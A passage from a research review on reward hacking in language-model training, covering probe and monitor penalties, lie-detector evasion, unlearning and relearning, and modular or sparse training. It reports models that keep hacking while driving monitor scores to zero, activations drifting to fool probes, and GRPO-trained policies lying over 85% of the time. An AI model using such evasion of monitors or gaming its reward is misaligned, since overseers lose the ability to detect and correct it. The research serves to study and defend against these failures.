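| Correct | 0.0001 | 10 | 91.3 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Correct | 0.1 | 10 | 85.1 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
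| Correct | 0.1 | 2 | 85.1 | 2.4 | 15.5 |
| Mixed | 0.1 | 10 | 81.6 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Mixed | 0.1 | 1 | 81.6 | 29.8 | 38.8 |
| Mixed | 0.1 | 0.5 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 52.5 |

A hack that passes the visible tests gets a reward of 1 − λψ, where ψ is its monitor score and λ is the penalty weight. An honest failure gets 0 if its monitor score is 0, so the hack gets a higher reward whenever ψ is below 1/λ. That includes practically every hack when λ is 0.5 or 1, but only hacks scoring below 0.5 when λ is 2, and below 0.1 when λ is 10. The comparison with honest failure matters most early in training because honest success was rare. Honest passes made up only 5–8% of attempts without a penalty, but rose to 27–32% with the generation probe and λ at 2 or 10.

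The KL coefficient mattered much less here than the Atlas results suggest. With λ at 10, both probes kept cheating below 5% even when β was a thousand times smaller. The likely reason is the quality of the monitor. Jiang and colleagues trained it on 133,009 interactions in which the same model did the same kind of task, so few easy hacks probably scored near zero. A developer who doesn't know in advance what the hacks will look like can't collect such a dataset.

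Another reason for caution is that the prompts Jiang and colleagues used to collect their data told the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", so the experiment tests whether a penalty can suppress hacking that the prompt invited. An LLM judge also decided which passing answers were honest, and only 16–17% of attempts both counted as honest and passed a hidden set of tests. Many of the others may contain bugs, but some could be hacks that the judge missed. Still, direct penalties can work. The 16–17% is far above the 3–6% without a penalty, and with λ at 10, cheating stayed under 1% late in a longer run of 360 steps.

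### When honesty pays

How accurate a monitor must be for a penalty to deter hacking depends on the average reward for an honest attempt. In the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, passing the tests is worth 3 points and code that compiles is worth 0.5. If a monitor is right 90% of the time and each flag deducts 3 points, a hack that always passes scores 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt with a 35% chance of success and a 10% chance of a false flag scores 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

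Honesty earns more reward than hacking, but only by a small margin. If the model finds a form of the hack that the monitor catches less than 75% of the time, hacking earns more. Real monitors' detection rates can fall much further than this. In the biography environment, a probe that caught 68% of the false claims in its training data caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during reinforcement learning.

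Making tasks easier to solve honestly also reduces hacking. Without a monitor, every run on the hard coding problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. Wong and colleagues combined easier problems with more sensitive thresholds. They also used a stronger judge or, for probes, replaced penalties with filtering. In the medical chat environment, these changes reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, hacking fell by 86 percentage points with the improved judge but by only 9 with the improved probe. They conclude that no method fully removed hacking without reducing performance.

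In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) had found a similar split in a setting without code. They gave the model 2 points for a lie that the detector missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it caught. If the detector caught a third of its lies, the model would earn the same on average by lying as by telling the truth (⅔ × 2 − ⅓ × 1 = 1). If it caught more, telling the truth would earn more, unless the model learned which lies the detector missed.

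Whether models learned to evade the detector depended on the training method. GRPO sometimes produced policies that evaded it and lied more than 85% of the time, but produced honest policies when the detection rate was high enough or the KL regularisation strong enough. DPO (direct preference optimisation) learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, so the model has no opportunity to try out new lies. DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. The starting models had already been through honesty training, so KL regularisation pulled them back towards honesty. Such regularisation would presumably help much less with a model that hacked from the start.

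### Low monitor scores and high hack rates

Zhou and Tao show that a developer who lacks true labels and judges a penalty by the monitor's own score can be misled. They adapted the Atlas environment and trained Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against three monitors, with three runs per monitor that differed only in random seed. One monitor was a probe. The other two cut off the model's written reasoning at set points, prompted it for an answer, and measured how early it had settled on its final answer. Early commitment is suspicious because a hard-coded answer is available from the start. On stored examples, the three monitors had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.78. Zhou and Tao dropped a fourth monitor, an LLM judge, because its AUC of 0.505 was no better than chance.

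The hack rate here is the share of answers that passed the visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Among runs with near-zero monitor scores after training, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.97. With no monitor, it was 0.98.

The three probe runs, at 0.95 to 0.97, don't test evasion, because the models were in effect training with no penalty. Zhou and Tao had checked the probe at the end of the model's code, but the training program read it after an appended question about truthfulness, where its score was about 0.000000001 from the first recorded step.

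The most informative runs are the six that used early-commitment monitors. All six ended with a median score of exactly 0, but three had hack rates between 0.09 and 0.16, and the other three had rates between 0.88 and 0.94. In the second group, the models achieved a low score without giving up the hack. This was easy because an answer was penalised only for committing earlier than the average of its group. If every answer in a group committed equally early, none was penalised.

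These experiments used weak KL regularisation (β = 0.0001) and fairly weak monitors, so they don't contradict the honest results in the Atlas. Three runs per monitor are also too few to show which monitor is better, and the runs with less hacking might have got worse if training had continued past step 120. But the experiments do show that a low score can accompany either result under identical settings. Hidden tests not used in training distinguished the two results. Ward and colleagues' reward-penalty baseline needs the same kind of check.

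*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) had already made researchers wary of scores like these. It added a monitor of the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) to the reward. Zhou and Tao summarise the paper as finding that a penalty can suppress the visible evidence of misbehaviour faster than the misbehaviour itself. They also cite work in which supervising only the final output led models to obscure their reasoning, a problem that designs with separate reasoning and output models are meant to avoid.

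### The dispute over probes in the reward

Some AI safety researchers call training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique". They want to use the tools that read those internals to audit the finished model, and they expect training against these tools to make them unreliable.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how the probe enters training. Let q(h(y)) be the probe's score on the activations h(y) that go with answer y. The full gradient of the average penalised reward has two parts:

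average of [(R(y) − λq(h(y)))·∇log π(y)] − λ × average of [∇q(h(y))]

The gradient of a reward that penalises a probe's score has two parts. The first makes answers more or less likely according to their reward. The second changes the activations behind a given answer so that the probe's score falls. Training uses the second part if a developer adds the probe's score to the loss and lets gradients pass through the probe. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO use only the first part, because they treat each reward as a fixed number.

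At any one training step, an answer's text and the model's current weights determine its activations. If the same answer appears twice in a group of samples, both copies therefore have the same activations, and the reward can't favour one over the other. This suggests that penalising the monitor's score can teach the model to write different hacks, but gives it no direct incentive to write the same hack with different activations.

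Critics reply that reinforcement learning is designed to optimise objectives that have no usable gradient. The same weights produce both the text and the activations, so updates that favour low-scoring answers can change both. Training may also reinforce evasion even when it is rare. A coding run by Wong and colleagues samples 256 answers at each of 400 steps, or 102,400 in all, so a hack that evades the probe once in 20,000 answers would appear about five times. If it were the only success in its group of 16, its advantage would be √15, or about 3.9, which would strongly reinforce it.

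The evidence from Wong and colleagues also goes against the stronger form of the Atlas's claim. In their probe-penalty runs, the model first started using hacks that the probe already misclassified. Once hacking was common, its activations also drifted. For the same text, the probe's score was on average 0.24 lower on the trained model's activations than on the original model's. When they discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them, some models still hacked, but the activations did not drift. If drift were only a by-product of learning to hack, it should have appeared there too.

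The gradient argument is correct, but it doesn't rule out this indirect route. Which effect dominates seems to depend on the setup. Wong and colleagues used one small model, a different kind of probe and no length penalty. Their results also changed between versions. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, in an earlier version of their coding environment, a probe penalty eliminated hacking in every run and beat an artificial monitor with 90% accuracy. The later study found no such advantage for real probes.

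Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model avoids the problem of drifting activations. The trained model writes the answer, the frozen copy processes it, and the probe scores the copy's activations. The score then depends only on the text, so the second part of the gradient is exactly zero.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model from Google. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims, the model kept, retracted or corrected each one, and a second set of probes graded the result. The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Most of this reduction came from running the probes and corrections during use, and the trained model's own writing accounted for only 10 of the 58 percentage points.

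The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. Prasad and colleagues suggest that learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probe, but accept that further optimisation could change this. Their evaluation used largely the same grading system that produced the probes' training labels, so it could share some of the labels' mistakes.

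In *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, Nanda (2026) offers a broader defence, arguing that all training optimises some proxy and that nobody has shown that outputs are acceptable proxies while internals are not. He also expects training to take the easiest route, so a probe doesn't have to withstand every evasion, as long as evading it is harder than behaving well. He worries more about repeatedly retraining the probe during a run, which might teach the network to represent the behaviour in ways no probe can read. If the probe is frozen, the developer can probably still train a new one afterwards.

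One commenter on Nanda's essay objected that the crucial thing is to have a detector that training never touched. If a developer trains on internals and the bad behaviour disappears, the internals may simply have become harder to read. Another guessed that putting a probe in the reward could be worse than passing gradients through it, because the evasion might carry over to other probes. (Deliberate attacks are a further concern, and Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that monitors of activations are vulnerable to them, some less than others.)

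Two results suggest that the kind of detector a developer holds back from training matters. When Wong and colleagues trained against one LLM judge, its accuracy dropped by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training dropped by 30% to 34% on the same answers. Jiang and colleagues penalised the score of a classifier that used only the words in the final files. The classifier's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14, and cheating returned to 46% of the passing answers in training, but their generation probe, which they had kept out of that run's reward, still flagged 96% of the hacks.

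## Where behaviours sit in ordinarily trained networks

A penalty that stops a model from misbehaving may leave most of the mechanism that produced the misbehaviour in its weights. A little further training could then bring the misbehaviour back. Researchers have looked for such remaining mechanisms in networks that were not trained to localise any behaviour. Most of this work concerns toxic language and factual knowledge, so it bears only indirectly on reward hacking.

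### Toxic language after preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, followed toxic language through preference training in GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model with 24 layers. They concentrated on the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block in each layer, which processes one word position at a time. Its output is a weighted sum over its neurons:

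MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the list of activations entering the block. Neuron i has a key vector kᵢ, which determines what it responds to, and a value vector vᵢ, which it adds to the activations when it responds. The function σ leaves strong positive matches almost unchanged and maps negative ones to near zero.

Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe that distinguished toxic from harmless comments with 94% accuracy, then picked out the 128 value vectors closest to the probe in direction. One, in layer 19, makes swear words more likely. Another, in layer 12, promotes words such as "delusional" and "arrogant". Subtracting the layer 19 vector from the final layer's activations cut the average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305. The direction therefore affected what the model wrote, as well as being associated with toxicity. But this does not show that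 the layer 19 neuron was necessary, since the subtraction counteracts the direction no matter which neurons contributed to it.

They next trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, and the score fell to 0.208. The toxic value vectors barely moved, and every parameter kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old version, where 1 means an identical direction. Instead, tiny changes in many earlier neurons together shifted x, the input to the toxic neurons, away from the toxic keys. Most of those earlier neurons were inactive on these prompts, with activations slightly below zero. Training moved their value vectors in the opposite direction to the shift, and multiplying by a small negative activation reversed that movement, so it contributed to the shift.

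Lee and colleagues restored the behaviour by multiplying just seven toxic key vectors by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about where it had started, with no loss of fluency. To see how this could work, using invented numbers, suppose training had reduced the match x · k from 1 to 0.1. With GPT-2's σ, the response would fall from 0.84 to 0.05. Multiplying k by ten would bring the match back to 1 and the response back to 0.84.

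However, boosting vectors that promote toxic words tenfold might make any model more toxic. The test shows that these vectors still work after training, but not that training reduced toxicity by bypassing them.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that second claim in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. In four pre-DPO models, they set the activations of chosen neurons to their average values after DPO. If lower activations in toxic neurons explained the reduction in toxicity, this patch should have reproduced most of it. The table gives average toxicity scores from a different classifier, so they are not comparable with the scores above.

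| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Patching the 256 most toxic neurons | Patching four larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 neurons accounted for 24% of the improvement in GPT-2 Medium and 2.5% to 17% in the larger models. The rest came from shifts spread across all the MLP neurons. Between 52% and 58% of neurons added less to the toxic direction than before, and the others added more.

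Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that added less toxicity after DPO into four groups, by whether their value vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before DPO. Patching all four groups roughly matched DPO or beat it. But the groups make up more than half of all MLP neurons, so the effect is hardly localised.

The two studies are compatible. A few vectors that can produce toxic words are easy to find, while the change that suppresses them is spread thinly across the network. A change spread this way can still be fragile. Yang and colleagues cite work in which removing just 3% of targeted parameters undid a model's safety training.

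Lee and colleagues suspect that KL regularisation explains why the changes were so small and so widespread. Strong KL regularisation was one of the settings that produced honest models in the *Obfuscation Atlas* experiments, but if Lee and colleagues are right, it may also leave the old mechanisms in place for later training to reactivate.

Attempts to remove facts show a similar pattern. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose specified knowledge. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that unlearning methods mostly suppress the vectors associated with a concept while the model is running, whereas ablating those vectors removes the knowledge. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's activations on the same inputs before and after unlearning, and found that they stayed nearly the same through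 the first two-thirds of the layers, then diverged sharply. This fits the idea that the knowledge survives in the earlier layers, although similar activations don't prove that the model could still use it.

### Changing a fact from somewhere else

If the machinery survives, the obvious next step is to find it and change it directly. Causal tracing is a well-known way of looking. Given the start of a sentence about which city the Space Needle is in, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, assigns a probability of 0.923 to "Seattle". Adding random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then copies the original activations from a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run and measures how much of the probability comes back:

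tracing effect = (restored − noised) ÷ (original − noised)

If one set of layers brought the probability back to 0.5, its tracing effect would be 0.54. Tracing gives stronger evidence than a probe, because the later layers must use the restored information to produce the answer. It doesn't show that the restored layers are necessary, since the same information could travel by another route.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* compared tracing effects with the success of ROME, which replaces a fact by changing one weight matrix. Across 652 facts, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at ROME's usual layer and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

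Edit success varied little within each layer for tracing to predict, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. If a developer can install a new answer at nearly any layer, a successful edit at one layer is poor evidence that the old answer was stored there. The study also tried an editing task designed to resemble tracing more closely. On that task, tracing effects were related to edit success, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better.

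Perhaps tracing simply finds the wrong places. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, removed this uncertainty by deciding the location themselves. They worked with two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors:

1. They trained the whole model on 90% of the questions, which it was meant to keep.
2. They chose 10% of the MLP value vectors at random and trained only those on the remaining questions.
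3. They tried to unlearn those remaining questions, changing either the same 10% of vectors or a different random 10%.

Knowing the right location made almost no difference to unlearning. With one common method on the Llama model, the overall score for forgetting while retaining everything else was 0.619 with the true location and 0.625 with the random one. Across four unlearning methods and two models, none of the differences was close to statistically significant. Five runs per condition can't rule out a small benefit, but the average differences were tiny. Existing tools for finding the right vectors did worse than choosing vectors at random.

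Lee, Hwang and colleagues then ran a test that was more likely to show an advantage for the true location. They trained each region to make the MLP outputs at every layer match those of the model that had never seen the forgotten questions. Training the random region worked about as well as training the true one.

One part of a network can cancel what another part contributes, even when only the second part learned the fact. *The Hydra Effect* described the opposite case, in which later layers compensate for an ablated one. In both cases, the output is a poor guide to what any single part contains. Lee, Hwang and colleagues measured how well a model forgot and how much else it retained, but their main experiments did not retrain the model to see whether the facts came back. Suppressing a fact in either of two regions could therefore work equally well at first but hold up differently under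 retraining.

### Whether the removed knowledge comes back

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested relearning and found that it mattered where the model was edited. They argued that a model recalls an athlete's sport in two stages. Certain MLP layers look up the sport and add it to the model's internal representation of the athlete, then later components extract it and turn it into the next word. Methods that trace effects on the output tend to select the extraction components, because all the model's output about sports passes through them. Changing these components can block the usual way of expressing a fact while leaving the fact in the earlier activations.

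To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained probes at every layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply. They then fine-tuned only the chosen components in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, to make the models assign a wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes. They kept the number of trainable parameters the same for each method of choosing components.

The relearning test involved retraining each edited model on the correct sports of half the athletes and testing it on the other half. One athlete's sport can't be inferred from another's, so any systematic improvement on the second half has to come from knowledge that was still in the weights. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits chosen by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes could also still read the original sport almost perfectly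 from the early layers of models edited by output tracing.

This complicates ranking evidence that information is readable at a location below evidence that the location is necessary. A component that many answers pass through on the way to the output is necessary for all of them, but deleting it doesn't delete the information stored earlier in the network. Guo and colleagues found a better place to edit by combining probes with an account of how the model recalls facts and looking for where the information first appeared.

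The evidence is narrower than it appears from the headline numbers, because only one of the editing tasks could distinguish the methods on relearning. In another, the models had to forget every player of one sport, and retraining them on half of those players also taught them the answer for the rest. In a third set of tasks, which used more varied facts, retraining recovered nothing whichever components had been edited. Where retraining recovered a fifth of the information, the edit had not removed all of it.

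Deleting neurons does not guarantee that a behaviour stays removed either. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) studied relearning after pruning, and Guo and colleagues cite it among several studies in which a small amount of retraining brought back unwanted knowledge or tendencies. Pruning can show that a set of neurons was necessary for a behaviour at the time, and retraining the pruned network tests whether the behaviour was confined to them.

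The most recent controlled test combines a known location with a relearning attack. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted personal details of 1,200 invented people in models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Training on a group's details updated only that group's weights. With only 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models did not memorise the details reliably. The models were meant to forget people from three of the groups and remember people from the other three.

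Boglioni and colleagues then measured whether unlearning changed the right weights. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the true location shows more sign of targeted change than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method was SimNPO, which trains the model to avoid the unwanted answers and can change any weight. It scored 0.515. OracleGrad, a comparison method that was given the true location and could change only the weights there, scored 0.915.

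After unlearning, the researchers fine-tuned the models on details of people in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They then prompted the models 200 times about each forgotten person and counted a leak if the correct detail appeared even once. This standard is demanding, because a detail with an independent 0.5% chance of appearing in each response would count as leaked 63% of the time. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, SimNPO leaked more, and two methods that try to locate knowledge before changing it leaked large portions of the forget set.

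Boglioni and colleagues take this as evidence that precise targeting makes forgetting more durable. They may well be right, but other differences could explain part of the result. OracleGrad and SimNPO use different training objectives, and the comparison did not include OracleGrad restricted to random weights. In experiments by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, the apparent advantage of location disappeared when this control was added.

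OracleGrad had also made the models forget the email addresses more thoroughly before the attack began. In the smaller model, 1.6% of the tokens in the answers still matched the true address after OracleGrad, compared with 17.7% after SimNPO. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, both methods had brought the match below 7%, and they resisted the attack equally well. Some of the difference in leakage might therefore be due to how thoroughly the models had forgotten the data, rather than where each method made its changes.

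The 2025 and 2026 experiments suggest that a developer can stop a model from stating a fact without knowing where the fact is actually stored. Knowing the location may help the removal last, but nobody has yet shown this with the training objective and the initial amount of forgetting held equal.

### The cost of shared structure

Removing knowledge from a network can have a lasting effect and still do too much damage elsewhere. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether this damage depends on how much structure the unwanted knowledge shares with the rest of the network. They trained six models of 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia articles. One had ordinary training throughout. The other five used a form of gradient routing, which separated representations of biology from those of other subjects,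 for anywhere from the last 20% of training to all of it. The researchers then applied the same three unlearning methods to all six models, without deleting any parameters.

Wybitul and colleagues compared the models after unlearning had increased each one's biology loss by the same amount. With two of the three unlearning methods, the ordinarily trained model lost about four times as much performance on unrelated text as the most separated models. With the third, it lost about 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that routing may also have changed other properties of the models. But the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so the difference must come from how the models were trained.

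This result shows how much removal harms a model's other abilities. The study did not retrain the models afterwards, so it does not show whether the removal lasts. Removing reward hacking could do more harm, because hacking shares most of its skills with honest programming, whereas the biology articles cover a fairly distinct subject and made up under 4% of the training text.

### Finding a location with a faulty monitor

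The methods for finding a behaviour all start from examples of it. The search for toxic vectors in GPT-2 began with a probe trained on labelled comments, and the edits to facts about which sports athletes play began with a list of athletes. A developer looking for reward hacking would have to get the examples from a monitor, which misses some kinds of reward hacking.

For example, suppose a monitor recognises swearing but not insults. It would lead the developer to the toxic vector in layer 19 that promotes swear words, but not to the one in layer 12 that promotes "delusional" and "arrogant". If the developer deleted only the first, the model could still produce insults, and it could produce more of them if training resumed with a reward that insults happened to increase. Locating a behaviour after training therefore helps with the forms a monitor misses only if they depend on the same parts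 of the network as the forms it flags. A developer who has another way of recognising the missed forms can test this directly with an ablation.

Further optimisation is also a harder test than these studies used. Ablation leaves the other weights fixed and recovery fine-tuning supplies chosen examples, whereas reinforcement learning can find forms of the behaviour that nobody thought to test. Activations can also drift during training, as they did in the coding experiments with deception probes, so a location found before training may be wrong by the end. The most relevant experiment would remove a located hacking mechanism, resume reinforcement learning with the same faulty reward, and count the hacks the monitor misses. None of the toxicity, editing or unlearning studies described here did this.

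Retraining on some examples and testing on others also works less well for hacks than for facts. Guo and colleagues could retrain on half the athletes and test on the others because the facts were independent, as were the facts about Boglioni and colleagues' invented people. Hacks are not independent, so a model retrained on half of them would probably learn that hacking is rewarded and generalise to the rest. The same kind of generalisation spoiled the relearning test for a whole sport.

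Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary dense networks may not store memories in any one place. They suggest that when training involves sensitive data, it may be better to confine what the model memorises to particular parameters or modules from the start.

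## Separate modules, sparse connections and split reward models

A developer who wants to confine a behaviour from the start can either choose its location or penalise the network's connections and let modules form during training. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) gave every neuron a position in space and added a loss term that penalises long connections. They named the method brain-inspired modular training, because long nerve fibres use up a brain's energy and volume.

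### A cost on connections

In the two-dimensional version, each layer is a row of neurons. A connection between horizontal positions x and x′ in neighbouring rows has length

d = A|x − x′| + y

where y is the gap between rows and A sets how much sideways distance counts. Training then minimises

prediction loss + λ(Σ d·|w| + Σ y·|b|)

where w stands for each connection weight, b for each neuron's constant term, and λ for the strength of the penalty. With A = 2 and y = 0.1, a connection straight to the next row has length 0.1. One that also moves 0.5 sideways has length 1.1, so it costs 11 times as much for the same weight. Every 200 steps, the training program also swaps important neurons within a layer if this lowers the total cost. A swap carries a neuron's connections along with it, so the network's output stays the same.

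When Liu and colleagues trained a network to compute two unrelated formulas, it split into two parallel parts, each connected only to the inputs its formula needed. A network trained on the related formulas x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃² instead computed each square once and reused it. A penalty on connections should encourage this sharing, since a second copy would need its own connections. Reward hacking shares most of its skills with honest programming, so the same penalty would probably make a network use many of the same parts for both.

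Visible modules don't always correspond to separate behaviours either. A network trained on addition modulo 59 (keeping only the remainder after division by 59) formed three modules. Knocking out any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, so all three contributed to the same task. The arrangement of modules also varied with the random seed, so a developer would still have to search for a behaviour after training. Designs such as DEMix avoid that search by assigning each domain of text its own expert layers before training.

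The method reduced accuracy on handwritten digits only slightly, from 98.5% to 98.0%. But Liu and colleagues worked only on toy problems and tested for legibility, meaning whether a person could see the structure. No experiment involved a faulty reward. A follow-up, *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), also concerns legibility.

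### Sparse language models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000.

They then looked for circuits, the small sets of connected parts that carry out a task. They wrote 20 tasks that each force a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning program learned an on/off switch for every node (a neuron, or a single channel into or out of a layer) to keep both the task loss and the circuit small. They replaced the output of each switched-off node with its average over the pre-training data, a method called mean ablation.

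The resulting circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with a similar pre-training loss. The circuit for closing a string had 12 nodes and 9 connections. Each circuit was sufficient for its task, since ablating everything outside it preserved performance, and necessary, since ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance. This is stronger evidence than necessity alone, but it doesn't establish confinement, because neither test involved retraining the network.

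The side effects of deletion are also uncertain. The main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the task uses only 9 of them, so deleting those components could disturb whatever the other 32 do. Some of the circuit's nodes also responded to more than one thing on ordinary code.

Legibility can still help a developer find blind spots. A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and it did, even in dense models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be interpreted, far more than in dense models.

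Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train frontier models this way. They didn't train the models against a faulty reward, and it is hard to guess what would happen if someone did. Sparse training might lead flagged and unflagged hacks to share one computation, so that deleting it would remove both. Or it might keep the hacks more separate than a dense network would, leaving few shared features to support absorption.

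### A regulariser that reduces hacking without localising it

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a regulariser under proxy pressure, but it doesn't separate anything. If J is the average proxy reward, training maximises

J − γ‖∇J‖²

The second term is the squared size of the gradient, weighted by γ. It steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacks often occupy sharp peaks, where a slight change in an answer greatly changes a faulty judge's score. In one experiment, a small model learned to fool an LLM judge by adding unnecessary brackets and invented formatting tags, and the gradient grew as the hacking began.

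The table gives some of their results for Qwen 2.5 models, in percent. The chat figures are win rates against reference answers, and the maths figures are true accuracy on test problems.

| Task and training reward | Model size | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, trained reward model | 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Maths, LLM judge | 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
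| Maths, LLM judge | 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Maths, rule-based check | 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |

The 1.5B model had an accuracy of 37.5% before training, so hacking the judge without regularisation destroyed almost all its ability. The maths results are more convincing than the chat result, because GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the preferences for the chat reward and judged the outcome.

Flatness doesn't guarantee honesty, though. In a two-way choice, the average push towards a hack is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of hacking. The reward landscape can therefore be as flat around a model that nearly always hacks as around one that hardly ever does, and the model that nearly always hacks gets more reward. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour flat but incorrect maxima, although they didn't observe this.

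Given these results, a test of localisation would also need a control network with comparable regularisation and no modules. Otherwise, if a modular network hacks less than an ordinary one, the reason might be that its training was regularised.

### Deleting a flaw from the reward model

In many training runs, the proxy is a reward model, a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Reward models often learn to score long answers higher. A developer can try to locate this bias inside the reward model and remove it before reinforcement learning starts. This approach localises a flaw in the proxy and leaves the policy as an ordinary network.

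Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two outputs, or heads, that read the same internal representation. Let Q(y) be the quality head's score for an answer y, N(y) the length head's score and len(y) the number of tokens. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss has three parts:

- ranking: −log σ(Q(y₁) + N(y₁) − Q(y₂) − N(y₂))
- length: |ρ(Q, len)| − ρ(N, len), calculated for the preferred answers and again for the rejected ones
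- orthogonality: |W_Q · W_N|

Here σ turns a difference in score into a probability, and ρ is the correlation across a batch. The ranking term uses the sum of the heads' scores, so N can account for whatever part of people's preferences comes from length. The length term reaches its minimum of −1 when Q is uncorrelated with length and N is perfectly correlated with it. The last term pushes the heads' weight vectors, W_Q and W_N, to be orthogonal. Chen and colleagues gave all the terms equal weight and discarded N before reinforcement learning.

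The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy at predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Chen and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model against Q with two reinforcement learning algorithms. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, GPT-4 rated its answers above those of models trained on an ordinary reward model. A direct length penalty gave a smaller improvement, but it was tested in fewer runs. Eight students who rated a sample of answers also preferred ODIN's.

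The correlation overstates how completely length was removed. Q's ranking matched human preference in 82.4% of pairs where people preferred the longer answer, but in only 45.4% of pairs where they preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs, so Q ranked the longer answer higher in roughly 73% of all pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model. A correlation calculated across all prompts can be near zero while comparisons within a prompt still favour length, and the comparisons within a prompt are what matter when the policy trains. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also classes ODIN among methods that rely on a linear assumption.

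Length is an unusually easy flaw to isolate because a program can measure it exactly. If the labels came from a monitor that consistently missed some kinds of hack, the second head would learn the flagged hacks, and Q could keep rewarding the ones the monitor missed.

### Which flaws come out

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried to remove several flaws from five finished reward models without retraining them. They call their method mechanistic reward shaping. To find the direction for hedging, for example, they compared the final activations for answers that began "I'm not entirely sure" with those for the same answers stated directly. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then removed that direction from every activation h before the reward head read it:

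h′ = h − (p·h)p

If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4), and the reward no longer depends on the first coordinate.

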